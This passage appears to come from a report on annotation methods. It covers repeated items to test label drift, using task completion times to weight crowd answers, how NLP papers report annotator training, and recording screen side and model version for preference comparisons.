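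| Repeated items, marked as such | Check whether people keep their early labels as often as their late ones |

Of these steps, only repeating items adds work for annotators. In the budget example, repeating three items per person would use 300 of the 5,000 labels. Three repeats are too few to judge an individual, but 300 are enough to show a large difference between early and late labels across the group, if half the repeats test each.

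Task completion times can also improve the labels directly. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (Venanzi, 2015) describes a method that estimates how long each task should take and uses the time a worker spent on it to judge how much to trust the answer. On two public datasets in which workers linked names in a text to the right person or thing, its results were up to 15% more accurate than those of other methods. Because beginners are slow for good reasons, such a method should probably also account for how many tasks the worker has already done.

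Current standards rarely require papers to report this much. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an audit of language processing research from 2018 to 2025, checks whether each paper mentions any screening of crowd workers and any training, such as practice rounds or calibration sessions. The training question is yes-or-no, so two papers can both get a "yes" even if one discarded the labels from 30 practice items and the other kept them in its dataset. A dataset should therefore mark practice labels and the points at which an annotator received feedback.

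For preference comparisons, the record should also include which answer appeared on the left and which model version wrote each one. Researchers can then check whether annotators favour one side of the screen and account for changes in the answers between model versions.
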